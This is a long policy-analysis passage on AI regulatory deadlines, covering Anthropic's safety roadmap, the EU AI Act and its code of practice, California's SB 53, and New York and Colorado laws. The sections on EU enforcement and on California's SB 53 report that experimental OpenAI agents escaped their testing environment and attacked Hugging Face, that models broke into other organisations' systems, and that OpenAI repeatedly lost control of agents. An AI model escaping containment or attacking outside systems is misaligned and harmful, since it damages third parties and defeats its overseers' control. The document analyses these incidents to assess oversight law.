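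Anthropic closed four other goals within three days of the date then in force: the data report, the launch of the security projects, the postponed security study and the prototype. This could mean that staff worked to the dates, that managers chose goals to fit the time available, or that managers declared on the day that whatever existed was enough. The prototype, at least, produced a working method for checking that a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights, which would reveal an attacker who had secretly altered the model. Anthropic now uses this method to sign all its internal model output and has caught one harmless error. Its *Frontier Red Team* page lists a published article on the technique, so outside experts can assess at least part of the work.

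Anthropic met five of the seven goals on time, a better record than the original Seoul signatories had, but those seven were the easier part of the roadmap, and the longest tasks are still unfinished. Anthropic was "highly confident" of meeting both goals due on 1 April, one of which only required it to choose and start some projects. As with the treaties that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom studied, the good record may partly reflect undemanding promises, since under Karnofsky's rule companies should choose targets they can achieve.

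### The goal due on 15 December

In early December 2026, the proposal on embedded evaluators was due within ten days. The roadmap listed it as open on 24 November, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published it since. Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. The proposal should explain how governments can support them, including who pays them, what they may see and how they stay independent.

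Anthropic can already draw on experience with outside evaluators. In September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. In October it gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

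Amodei's 30 November essay sets out five principles for legislation. One is embedded evaluators and another is pacing, the subject of the January goal. Anthropic could count the essay towards both the December and January goals, as it counted its June document towards the earlier policy goal. A fair test for the December goal would be whether the document Anthropic counts answers the goal's three questions in enough detail for a legislator to use. The January goal is easier to meet, since Anthropic may instead publish an explanation of why it decided against a proposal.

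### Who checked

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a check of whether it met its roadmap goals. Williams and Freund warned in March that the company would "effectively be grading its own homework", because it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. They suggested that it could at least commit to minimum staffing or spending for each goal. The policy provides for a yearly outside review, but this covers whether Anthropic follows its main procedures, not whether it meets its roadmap goals. Full-time employees can compare the complete roadmap with what they see at work and can report violations of the policy anonymously.

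Outsiders have examined the company's risk assessments more closely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The team saw extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

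A similar review of the roadmap would be much easier. An evaluator with employee-like access could check whether the company had made "a strong majority" of its listed security improvements, and the list could stay private.

### An ability that arrived before the dates

METR published both reviews on 5 November 2026. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research, the point at which AI help doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on its current ones. In its safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had said with some uncertainty that this model fell short of the threshold.

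Under the 2026 policy, reaching this threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. Two important goals were not due yet, with 52 days left to begin recording and monitoring all critical AI development and 233 days left to make broad security improvements. Anthropic could meet both deadlines and still spend months past the threshold without the finished protections. A capability trigger avoids this gap in principle by making safeguards due when the danger arises, but only if the company can build them in time and doesn't change the rule first.

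The old policy had used the same doubling of progress to define its highest research threshold. If Anthropic hadn't replaced that policy less than nine months earlier, it would have been required to have safeguards that Karnofsky thought it couldn't build without a long pause. It would have had to stop, use its escape clause or rewrite the policy while selling shares to the public.

Karnofsky had predicted that companies would assess their models more honestly once a finding of danger no longer forced them to stop. Anthropic's announcement fits that prediction, since the company declared the threshold met before any single model had clearly crossed it. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons not to hide such a fact from investors, and METR had just questioned Anthropic's earlier assessment. Faster AI progress in 2026 may also have left less room for doubt.

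In late November, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model until January, the same month its monitoring goal is due. A capability trigger would have required the monitoring to come before the training, but nothing in the roadmap requires that order.

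## The European Union's AI Act dates and code of practice

Anthropic can change its own deadlines whenever it likes, but only legislators can change those in the EU's AI Act. The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, and the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, gained the power to enforce them on schedule a year later. In the summer of 2026, legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems by a year or more, largely because standards bodies and governments hadn't finished the groundwork.

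### The timetable

The Act spread its duties over three years. The table combines the law firm Cooley's comparison of old and new dates with the deadlines public bodies had to meet.

| Original date | What was due | From whom | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Obeying bans on the most harmful uses, and AI literacy among staff | Companies and other users | Began on time, but legislators softened the literacy duty in 2026 |
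| 2 May 2025 | Code of practice | AI Office and outside experts | 69 days late |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models | Model makers | Began on time |
| 2 August 2025 | National supervisory authorities | EU countries | Many late |
| 2 February 2026 | Guidance on which systems are high-risk | Commission | Missed |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the general-purpose duties | AI Office | Powers began on time |
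| 2 August 2026 | Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes, and marking AI content | Companies and other users | Began on time, except marking by older systems, which moved to 2 December 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | A test scheme where companies try out AI under supervision | EU countries | Moved to 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing | Makers and users | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
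| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | Mostly manufacturers | Moved to 2 August 2028 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | Model makers | Unchanged |

Public bodies had to produce something by four of these dates. They missed three, and legislators moved the fourth. The dates on which a duty or power began held unless legislators passed a new law to change them, because a duty or power takes effect even if nobody has prepared for it.

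Governments that were late faced few consequences. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 EU countries had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). According to *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from Austria's Green party, Die Grünen, Austria still hadn't named an authority on 2 December 2026, which was 487 days after the deadline.

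### The code of practice

If the experts had not finished the code by 2 August 2025, the Act would have allowed the Commission to write common rules for model makers itself. This was a weak threat, because the Commission was free not to act on it. The experts finished on 10 July, and on 18 July the Commission published its guidance on which models the duties covered. Companies therefore had about two weeks with both documents before the duties began.

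A week before the code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French model maker Mistral, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause on both the general-purpose and the high-risk duties. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause. The general-purpose duties took effect on schedule, but less than five months after that reply, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties.

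Mistral signed the code that same month. So did Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Lobbying for a delay is therefore a poor measure of readiness, because a company that asks for one may still be able to comply.

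The safety chapter applies to makers of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Most of the chapter's deadlines are counted from an event rather than fixed to a calendar date.

| Event | What the company owes the AI Office | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the threshold, or the company learns that it will | A notification, which the Act itself requires | Two weeks |
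| The company notifies the Commission | A finished safety framework | Four weeks, and at least two weeks before release |
| The company releases the model | A report on its risks and safeguards | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | A first incident report | Five days |
| A serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A first incident report | Two days |

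These deadlines address a weakness of the Seoul promise, which set no date for safety reports on individual models. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI published three such reports between 22 and 42 days after release. Fifteen business days is about 21 calendar days, so all three would have reached the AI Office too late unless the companies had sent them there before publishing them.

Outsiders can't see most of what signatories have produced under the chapter. The frameworks and model reports go to the AI Office, and a company has to publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. No new company joined METR's list of public frameworks between the August date and the end of 2025. Mistral was still not on the list, though that isn't necessarily a breach. xAI adopted the code's vocabulary only a month before enforcement began.

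The European Commission says that most of the relevant companies have signed the code and are carrying it out, and that the AI Office spent the year before enforcement in "technical compliance dialogues" with them. These talks may have improved the companies' tests, but the Commission has an interest in reporting that its code works, and it hasn't published the documents that would let others judge.

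A regulator can clarify a promise before anyone relies on a loose reading of it. Some safety frameworks have a marginal-risk clause, which lets a company release a riskier model if its competitors are already releasing unsafe ones. Anthropic had such a clause from October 2024. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office said that companies could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). OpenAI had no such clarification before it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

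### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, the news service MLex reports. A Commission spokesman said most of the questions concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Makers of the most advanced models got extra questions about their risk duties.

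Mätzler, whose firm represents model makers, says the Office was very cooperative before August. He says the Office now expects companies to have used the year to prepare their documents, appoint a representative, and either sign the code or comply in another way.

The AI Office has so few companies to supervise that it could write to dozens of them within a month. A model maker can therefore expect a letter, while the sponsor of an overdue American clinical trial usually can't expect one. Reading the replies will take more work than sending the letters. Agence Europe put the Office's staff at 140, including 40 working on AI safety, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies.

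In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the OpenAI case from a company blog post. The code asks for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, but the public can't tell whether OpenAI sent one, or whether a model's attack on someone else's system counts as such a breach. The AI Office couldn't have fined anyone in July, because its powers didn't begin until weeks after the incidents came to light.

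By September the Commission's tone was much sharper. On 11 September its spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

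That is some evidence that the powers mattered, since the voluntary channel had produced too little and the Office could now demand more. It isn't clear how far the Office can go, because legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be that the models were still in testing, while many of the Act's duties concern models already on the market.

The Office can fine a model maker up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. By early December 2026, only four months after these powers began, no fine or formal case against a model maker had become public. For comparison, France took about eight months to impose its large fine on Google under the EU's privacy law.

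### Why the high-risk date moved

In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards, national authorities and arrangements for checking systems before sale, which together had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The standards matter because the Act's duties for high-risk systems are general. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage the software's risks, use suitable data and let people oversee the system. A standard would specify which tests to run and which records to keep, and a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without one, the company has to show that its own methods comply, and a regulator may later disagree.

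The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these texts in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. In autumn 2025 the two bodies were aiming for the end of 2026, months after companies would have had to comply. The Commission's guidance on which systems count as high-risk was also late. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches* reported, citing Euractiv, that the Commission would miss its deadline of 2 February 2026, the second missed deadline for that guidance. Some companies therefore couldn't be sure whether the duties applied to them.

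Industry had been asking for more time, and Cooley notes that EU countries had also raised concerns about the pace. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties until standards and other support were available, but no later than 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses or 2 August 2028 for products. Legislators kept both dates but dropped the link to standards.

The EU was probably right to drop the plan to start the rules only when the standards were finished. Companies' experts do much of the drafting in standards bodies, so the plan would have given some of the people writing the standards a reason to go slowly. A fixed date removes that reason, provided companies believe it won't move again.

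The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old date. For 250 of the 256 days between the proposal and 2 August, companies were legally facing a deadline that they had good reason to think would disappear. Late standards discouraged preparation in another way too. In the earlier example, where preparing costs 4 and being caught unready costs 10, a company prepares if it puts the chance of a delay below 60%. Suppose that without standards there is an even chance of having to redo half the work. Preparing now costs

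4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5

on average, and the company prepares only if the chance of a delay is below 50%. Missing standards therefore made a delay more likely and also lowered the chance of delay at which companies would stop preparing.

### The case for and against postponing

The best argument for the delay is that companies would have spent money without knowing what counted as compliance. A large bank can hire lawyers to interpret the Act and redo the work when the standard arrives, but a small maker of recruitment software may not be able to afford to do the work twice. Some products also need approval from an outside testing body before sale, and countries were late in setting up that system, so a manufacturer could have been ready and had nobody to approve its product. In many countries, the authority that would have checked compliance didn't exist yet, so keeping the date might have led companies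 to rush paperwork that nobody would read.

However, the standards were only one way to comply, and the duties had been public since 2024. Companies could have begun listing their AI systems, testing them for bias and deciding who would oversee them. Those that did spent money early on work their competitors could postpone, and they may be less willing to start early next time. The delay also means that people applying for jobs or loans wait another 16 months for the protections.

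The delay will also weaken the Act beyond those 16 months. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties apply to high-risk systems already on the market when they begin only if someone substantially modifies those systems afterwards. By moving the date, legislators therefore exempted another 16 months of new systems for as long as their design stays much the same. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A company that wants to avoid the duties now has a reason to launch in November 2027, so a rush of releases just before the new date would suggest that companies are avoiding them.

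Legislators could instead have kept the August 2026 date and delayed the fines until the standards were ready, just as they had delayed fines for general-purpose models. That would have kept the cut-off for older systems in place and rewarded companies that had prepared. But companies can easily ignore a duty that carries no penalty, especially if no regulator is talking to them. The AI Office could hold regular talks with a few dozen model makers, but no authority could do the same with the thousands of employers that use AI in hiring.

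I find the case for some delay fairly strong for products that need outside approval and weaker for the rest.

Reopening the law also let legislators change more than the dates. Besides softening the literacy duty, they narrowed the definition of a safety component, which decides whether AI in a product counts as high-risk, and removed most AI in machinery from the Act's direct scope. They rejected the Commission's proposal to drop registration for systems that fall in a high-risk area but that their makers judge not to be high-risk, and simplified registration instead.

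The new dates come without conditions. A company covered by the Act's high-risk duties gets extra time even if it does nothing until late 2027, whereas American railways got their second extension for automatic braking only if they had met milestones. The law also tells the Commission to request more standards for products that fall under both the Act and older safety rules, which adds to the workload of standards bodies that were already late.

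### What began on 2 December 2026

The same amending law banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies had about four months to comply, with no exemption for systems already on the market. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* lists a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. National authorities and the AI Office are responsible for enforcing the ban.

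Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that nine of the ten most-visited "nudifier" websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The ten had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Mantzarlis and his colleague Benjamin Shultz also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated photo, to avoid using a real person's picture. No site rejected the photo because of its content, eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

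The test doesn't quite prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the photo wasn't real. Many of the sites ask users to tick a box confirming consent. But under the law's preamble, such services should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown, and a box ticked by someone else hardly seems to meet that standard. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either to see how the sites process photos or to have a legal way to test the sites with real images that people have donated for the purpose.

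One site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". A single day is too short to judge enforcement, but it shows that the date alone made little difference to these sites. Before the privacy law's date in 2018, popular websites could rewrite a policy and carry on much as before, but a nudifier has no such easy step because the banned images are its whole business.

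The Commission's first action, on 2 December, was to ask Google, Apple and Meta, which have more to lose, how they keep such apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks. It did so under a different law, the Digital Services Act. If the companies remove the apps and advertisements, the sites could lose much of their traffic, even where no authority can reach the sites' owners. Once again the supporting document was late, with the Commission's guidelines on the ban still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

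On the same day, a second duty took effect for generative systems that were on the market before August 2026. They must now mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-made, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for violations (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Newer systems had been required to do this since 2 August. More than 180 organisations had already signed a separate code on such marking by then, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

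Some large companies didn't wait for the later date. Uuk reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark Claude's text, and OpenAI described its two marking methods, which it had extended to audio. But they probably needed the marks for new products anyway, so the four extra months helped them little. The delay mattered more to a company with one old system and no plans to replace it. Scanning such systems in November and again in January would show whether their developers worked to the later date.

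### Comparing the two paths

The postponement model predicts delay when many of those bound by a deadline are not ready to meet it and the decision-makers would rather not enforce it. The model fits the evidence so far on both paths.

| | General-purpose models | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Who owed the duties | A few dozen model makers | Makers and users of AI in many industries |
| Supporting text | Code of practice, ready 23 days before the date | Standards, not ready by the date |
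| Who enforces | Mainly the AI Office | Mainly national authorities, many named late |
| Possible fines | A year after the duties began | As soon as the duties began |
| Result | Date held | Date moved by 16 months |

The model is less good at explaining why the high-risk side was unready. In the flood-plain example, people build houses because they expect the government to rescue them. Under the AI Act, public authorities and standards bodies were late first, and companies may have been waiting for instructions. Some companies may also have hoped for a delay, but the timetable can be explained without assuming so. Figures on how many companies were ready in November 2025 and July 2026 would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

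Frontier AI also seemed like the kind of industry where one or two firms could force a delay by refusing to prepare. Meta refused to sign the code, but the date held. Its refusal may not have counted as being unready, because a company can comply without signing. The refusal also gave legislators no reason to act urgently, since nobody could be fined for another year. The date might have been less likely to hold if fines had applied from the start.

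The two paths differ in too many ways to tell which one decided the outcome. Politics may have mattered as much as readiness. Most of the largest model makers are American, while the high-risk duties fall on many European firms, which EU governments have more reason to help. The general-purpose date also arrived before the Commission proposed any delay, so keeping it required no decision. By the summer of 2026, models were breaking into other companies' systems, so relaxing the rules for model makers would have been hard to defend.

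According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), makers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with the duties. That deadline will allow a closer comparison, because the AI Office will enforce both sets of duties and many of the same companies owe them. But a company can also meet the 2027 deadline by withdrawing its old models, and the large developers replace theirs so often that few may still be on sale by then.

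## State and federal AI deadlines in the United States

In the United States, states and cities have set most of the legally binding deadlines for AI companies. Some have held and others have slipped, about as in Europe. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on schedule, 94 days after the governor signed it. Colorado gave companies more than 20 months to prepare for its AI law, then postponed it and later replaced it. SB 53 requires a few large developers to publish documents they write themselves, while Colorado's original law would have made thousands of employers, lenders and other businesses check the AI systems they use.

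### What SB 53 requires

A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a significant change, publish the new text and its reasons.

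| What the company owes | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | From 1 January 2026 | The public |
| Report on a new model | By the model's release | The public |
| Report on a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Summary of risks from using models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | The same office |

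The National Law Review's summary of the law gives the incident deadlines. The requirement in the second row closes the gap in the Seoul promise that allowed late model reports. The deadline in the last row is soft, although the law is binding, because the company can replace the three-month interval with its own.

A company can be fined for publishing nothing, for failing to report an incident or, under Business and Professions Code section 22757.15, for breaking its own framework. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum fine at $10 million instead of $1 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Gallagher puts Anthropic's yearly revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion. A company of that size earns $1 million in

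$1 million / ($20 billion / 8,760 hours) ≈ 0.44 hours

or about 26 minutes. The fine alone gives such a company little reason to hurry, though a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and might force it to hand over documents.

### Who was ready on 1 January 2026

At least two companies published frameworks written for the law by the day it took effect. Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December, 13 days early, and announced it in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI dated its framework 30 December.

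Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI already had public frameworks, written as voluntary policies. All five companies therefore had a framework, but they may not all have complied, because the law lists topics that a framework must cover and a voluntary policy may omit some of them. TensorFeed, a small AI news site, dates OpenAI's separate framework for the law to May 2026. If that is right, OpenAI relied on its older Preparedness Framework for the first months.

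Neither of the two December documents seems to have added much. xAI's mostly repeated its August text. It refers to published standards for managing AI risk, a subject the law covers, but much of its wording leaves the company free to choose, which makes the commitments hard to break. For example, it describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" and lists information that the company "may publish".

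Anthropic could have submitted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which at the time still contained the promise to pause, but it wrote a second document instead. Gallagher calls the second document significantly thinner, because it defines levels of risk without tying binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the law doesn't enforce.

SB 53 gives every company a reason to do the same. A company that breaks a specific promise in a voluntary policy faces criticism, but if the promise is in the legal document, it also faces a fine and a lawsuit. The safest choice is therefore to promise little in the legal document. The resulting documents resemble the undemanding treaties that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described, except that each company writes its own terms.

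Even if SB 53 had covered the stronger policy, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause. The law lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes and explains the change, and Anthropic did both when it dropped the promise in February 2026.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has argued that prescribing so little is a strength of the law, since the technology changes too fast for legislators to define best practice. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards but doesn't think the companies should either. She points to accounting, where an expert body overseen by a federal regulator writes the rules that auditors apply to companies.

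The timing of SB 53 supports Ball's argument in one respect. Unlike the EU's high-risk duties, SB 53 didn't have to wait for technical standards, because a developer needs none to describe its own practices. More than ten months after the law took effect, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting it into practice, still treated basic matters as choices for the state to make, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework should be. SB 53 could take effect on schedule with those matters unsettled because it required so little.

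California delayed another AI law that was due to begin on the same day as SB 53. In autumn 2025, legislators moved the start of the AI Transparency Act, which requires large AI services to offer ways of detecting AI-made content, from 1 January to 2 August 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025). To comply with that law, companies had to build detection tools, while for SB 53 they could adapt a document they already had.

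xAI treated two laws with that starting date in opposite ways. It published a framework for SB 53, but it sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data, according to Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*. A company may regard its training data as a trade secret, so obeying that law could cost it far more than describing its safety tests. Going to court is another way to move a hard deadline, and one company can try it without persuading any legislators.

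### An attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. California said the attack didn't meet its AI safety law's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Yet it looked like the kind of event for which the state had set its 15-day reporting deadline.

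The reason is that SB 53 counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. A deadline for reporting near misses would have been more useful here, because it would give the state time to act before anyone is injured.

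Even with a broader definition, the deadline would have had a weakness, because the 15 days begin when the company discovers the incident. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's office notes that OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped. A company that monitors its models badly discovers incidents later, so its reports are due later, and it has no deadline for incidents it never discovers.

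In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by 30 September OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models. According to the complaint, OpenAI later told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. An investigation with legal powers thus obtained a figure that the reporting deadline had not made public, and the state is still trying to get the remaining details.

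Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, his office announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The front page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The state wants civil penalties and a court order that could make OpenAI change how it tests its models, but SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a similar case.

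The suit's claims are still allegations. They concern how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public about them, not whether it filed a document on time. An earlier complaint came closer to testing SB 53. In February, as Fortune reported, The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards in its framework. Before 2026, that would have been a dispute about a voluntary promise, so the law changed what was at stake even though it didn't change the framework's text.

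The public can't yet tell how well companies have kept to the incident deadline because reports go to the state in confidence and, according to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), the state's duty to publish anonymised summaries starts on 1 January 2027. On 1 December 2026, CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reported on a new bill, backed by Bonta, that would set "speed limits" on AI development.

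### New York's later and shorter deadlines

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI that cover safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it applies from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeated violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million each.

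From January, some companies will owe similar reports to New York and California under different deadlines. This will allow a nearly fair comparison, which the record of voluntary promises doesn't, because the company and the type of task are the same. If a company files in New York within three days and sends California the same report that afternoon, the shorter deadline will have determined the timing of both reports. The comparison will work only if the two states' definitions of an incident overlap enough and both states publish the dates they received the reports.

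### Colorado's moving date

Colorado's legislature passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the businesses also had to assess each system's effects. The law was to take effect on 1 February 2026.

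Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and urged legislators to revise it before it took effect, so companies had good reason from the first day to expect a change. In the earlier example, a company stops preparing once it puts the chance of a delay above 60%. A governor's request for changes at signing could lead many companies to put the chance that high.

Colorado legislators failed to agree on a revision to the law in the spring of 2025. In a special session that August, they moved the law's start date to 30 June 2026 without settling what it should require. Steptoe, a law firm, was already warning clients that the law might be revised again. On 9 April 2026, less than three months before the new date, xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing it, as Simpson reports. In May, legislators replaced the law with a narrower one, which mainly requires telling people when an automated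 system helps decide about them and explaining decisions that go against them. It applies from 1 January 2027.

The date has therefore moved by 334 days in total, and the duties have shrunk. In the terms used for company promises, this is a revised commitment. Keeping the 2026 date would have given applicants more protection on paper, but it isn't clear how much they would have received in practice, since many businesses had been waiting for the final rules. The new law might do more good if businesses prepare for it.

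As in the EU, American legislators postponed the rules that bind many businesses in many industries and kept the ones that bind a few large developers. The cost of complying may explain this better than the number of companies. Suppose that updating a safety framework costs a developer 0.5, instead of the 4 in the earlier example, and that being unready still costs 10. The developer prepares as long as

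0.5 < 10 × (1 − q), which means q < 0.95

where q is the chance of a postponement. Even strong rumours of a delay wouldn't stop it, so it turns up ready and has little reason to lobby. An employer facing a cost of 4 stops at 0.6. The cheap duty survives doubts about its date that would sink the expensive one.

Colorado's regular legislative session doesn't open until after New Year, so another delay before 1 January 2027 would need a special session, like the one in August 2025, or a court order.

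### New York City's hiring law

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. Employers that use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law took effect on 1 January 2023, but the city department in charge was still writing the detailed rules. The department postponed enforcement to 15 April and then to 5 July, 185 days after the original date.

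In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) checked what employers had done by then. They had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites as a job applicant might. The students found bias audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices about automated tools from 13.

That looks like an almost complete failure, but the study's title points to a problem in interpreting it. The law applies only to tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer without an audit may be breaking the law, may use a tool that it considers exempt or may use no tool at all. The rate of compliance therefore depends on a number that nobody outside these companies knows:

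compliance rate = 18 / (391 × share of employers with a covered tool)

The compliance rate among employers with a covered tool was about 18% if a quarter of the employers had one, and about 92% if only a twentieth did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because the missing audits can't be counted as either obedience or violation. The American law on clinical trials poses a similar problem, but a public registry lists the trials, while New York City has no list of employers that use these tools.

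In December 2025, an audit by the State Comptroller found that the city had barely looked for violations. It reported that the department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. Few candidates would know that an algorithm had rejected them, so a system that relies on their complaints will miss most violations. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls about these tools to the city's helpline, and operators misrouted 75% of them.

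The department had reviewed the websites of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They called them only potential for the same reason that troubled Wright and colleagues. Even so, a gap this large suggests that the department's checks were shallow.

The extra six months gave the department time to write its rules. But it still had no way to find out which employers the rules covered, so it couldn't tell whether they had met the deadline.

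### Dates that presidents set for their own agencies

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It often sets deadlines, but these are weaker than deadlines Congress writes into law. Executive orders normally state that they create no rights enforceable in court, so only the White House can hold an agency to the deadline.

President Trump's order of December 2025 aimed to rein in state AI laws. The Justice Department set up a task force to challenge such laws in January, on schedule. Three harder steps were due on 11 March 2026, as listed in Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines*:

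- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain how consumer protection law applies to AI models, and when it overrides state laws.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a review of state AI laws and pick out the "onerous" ones for the task force.
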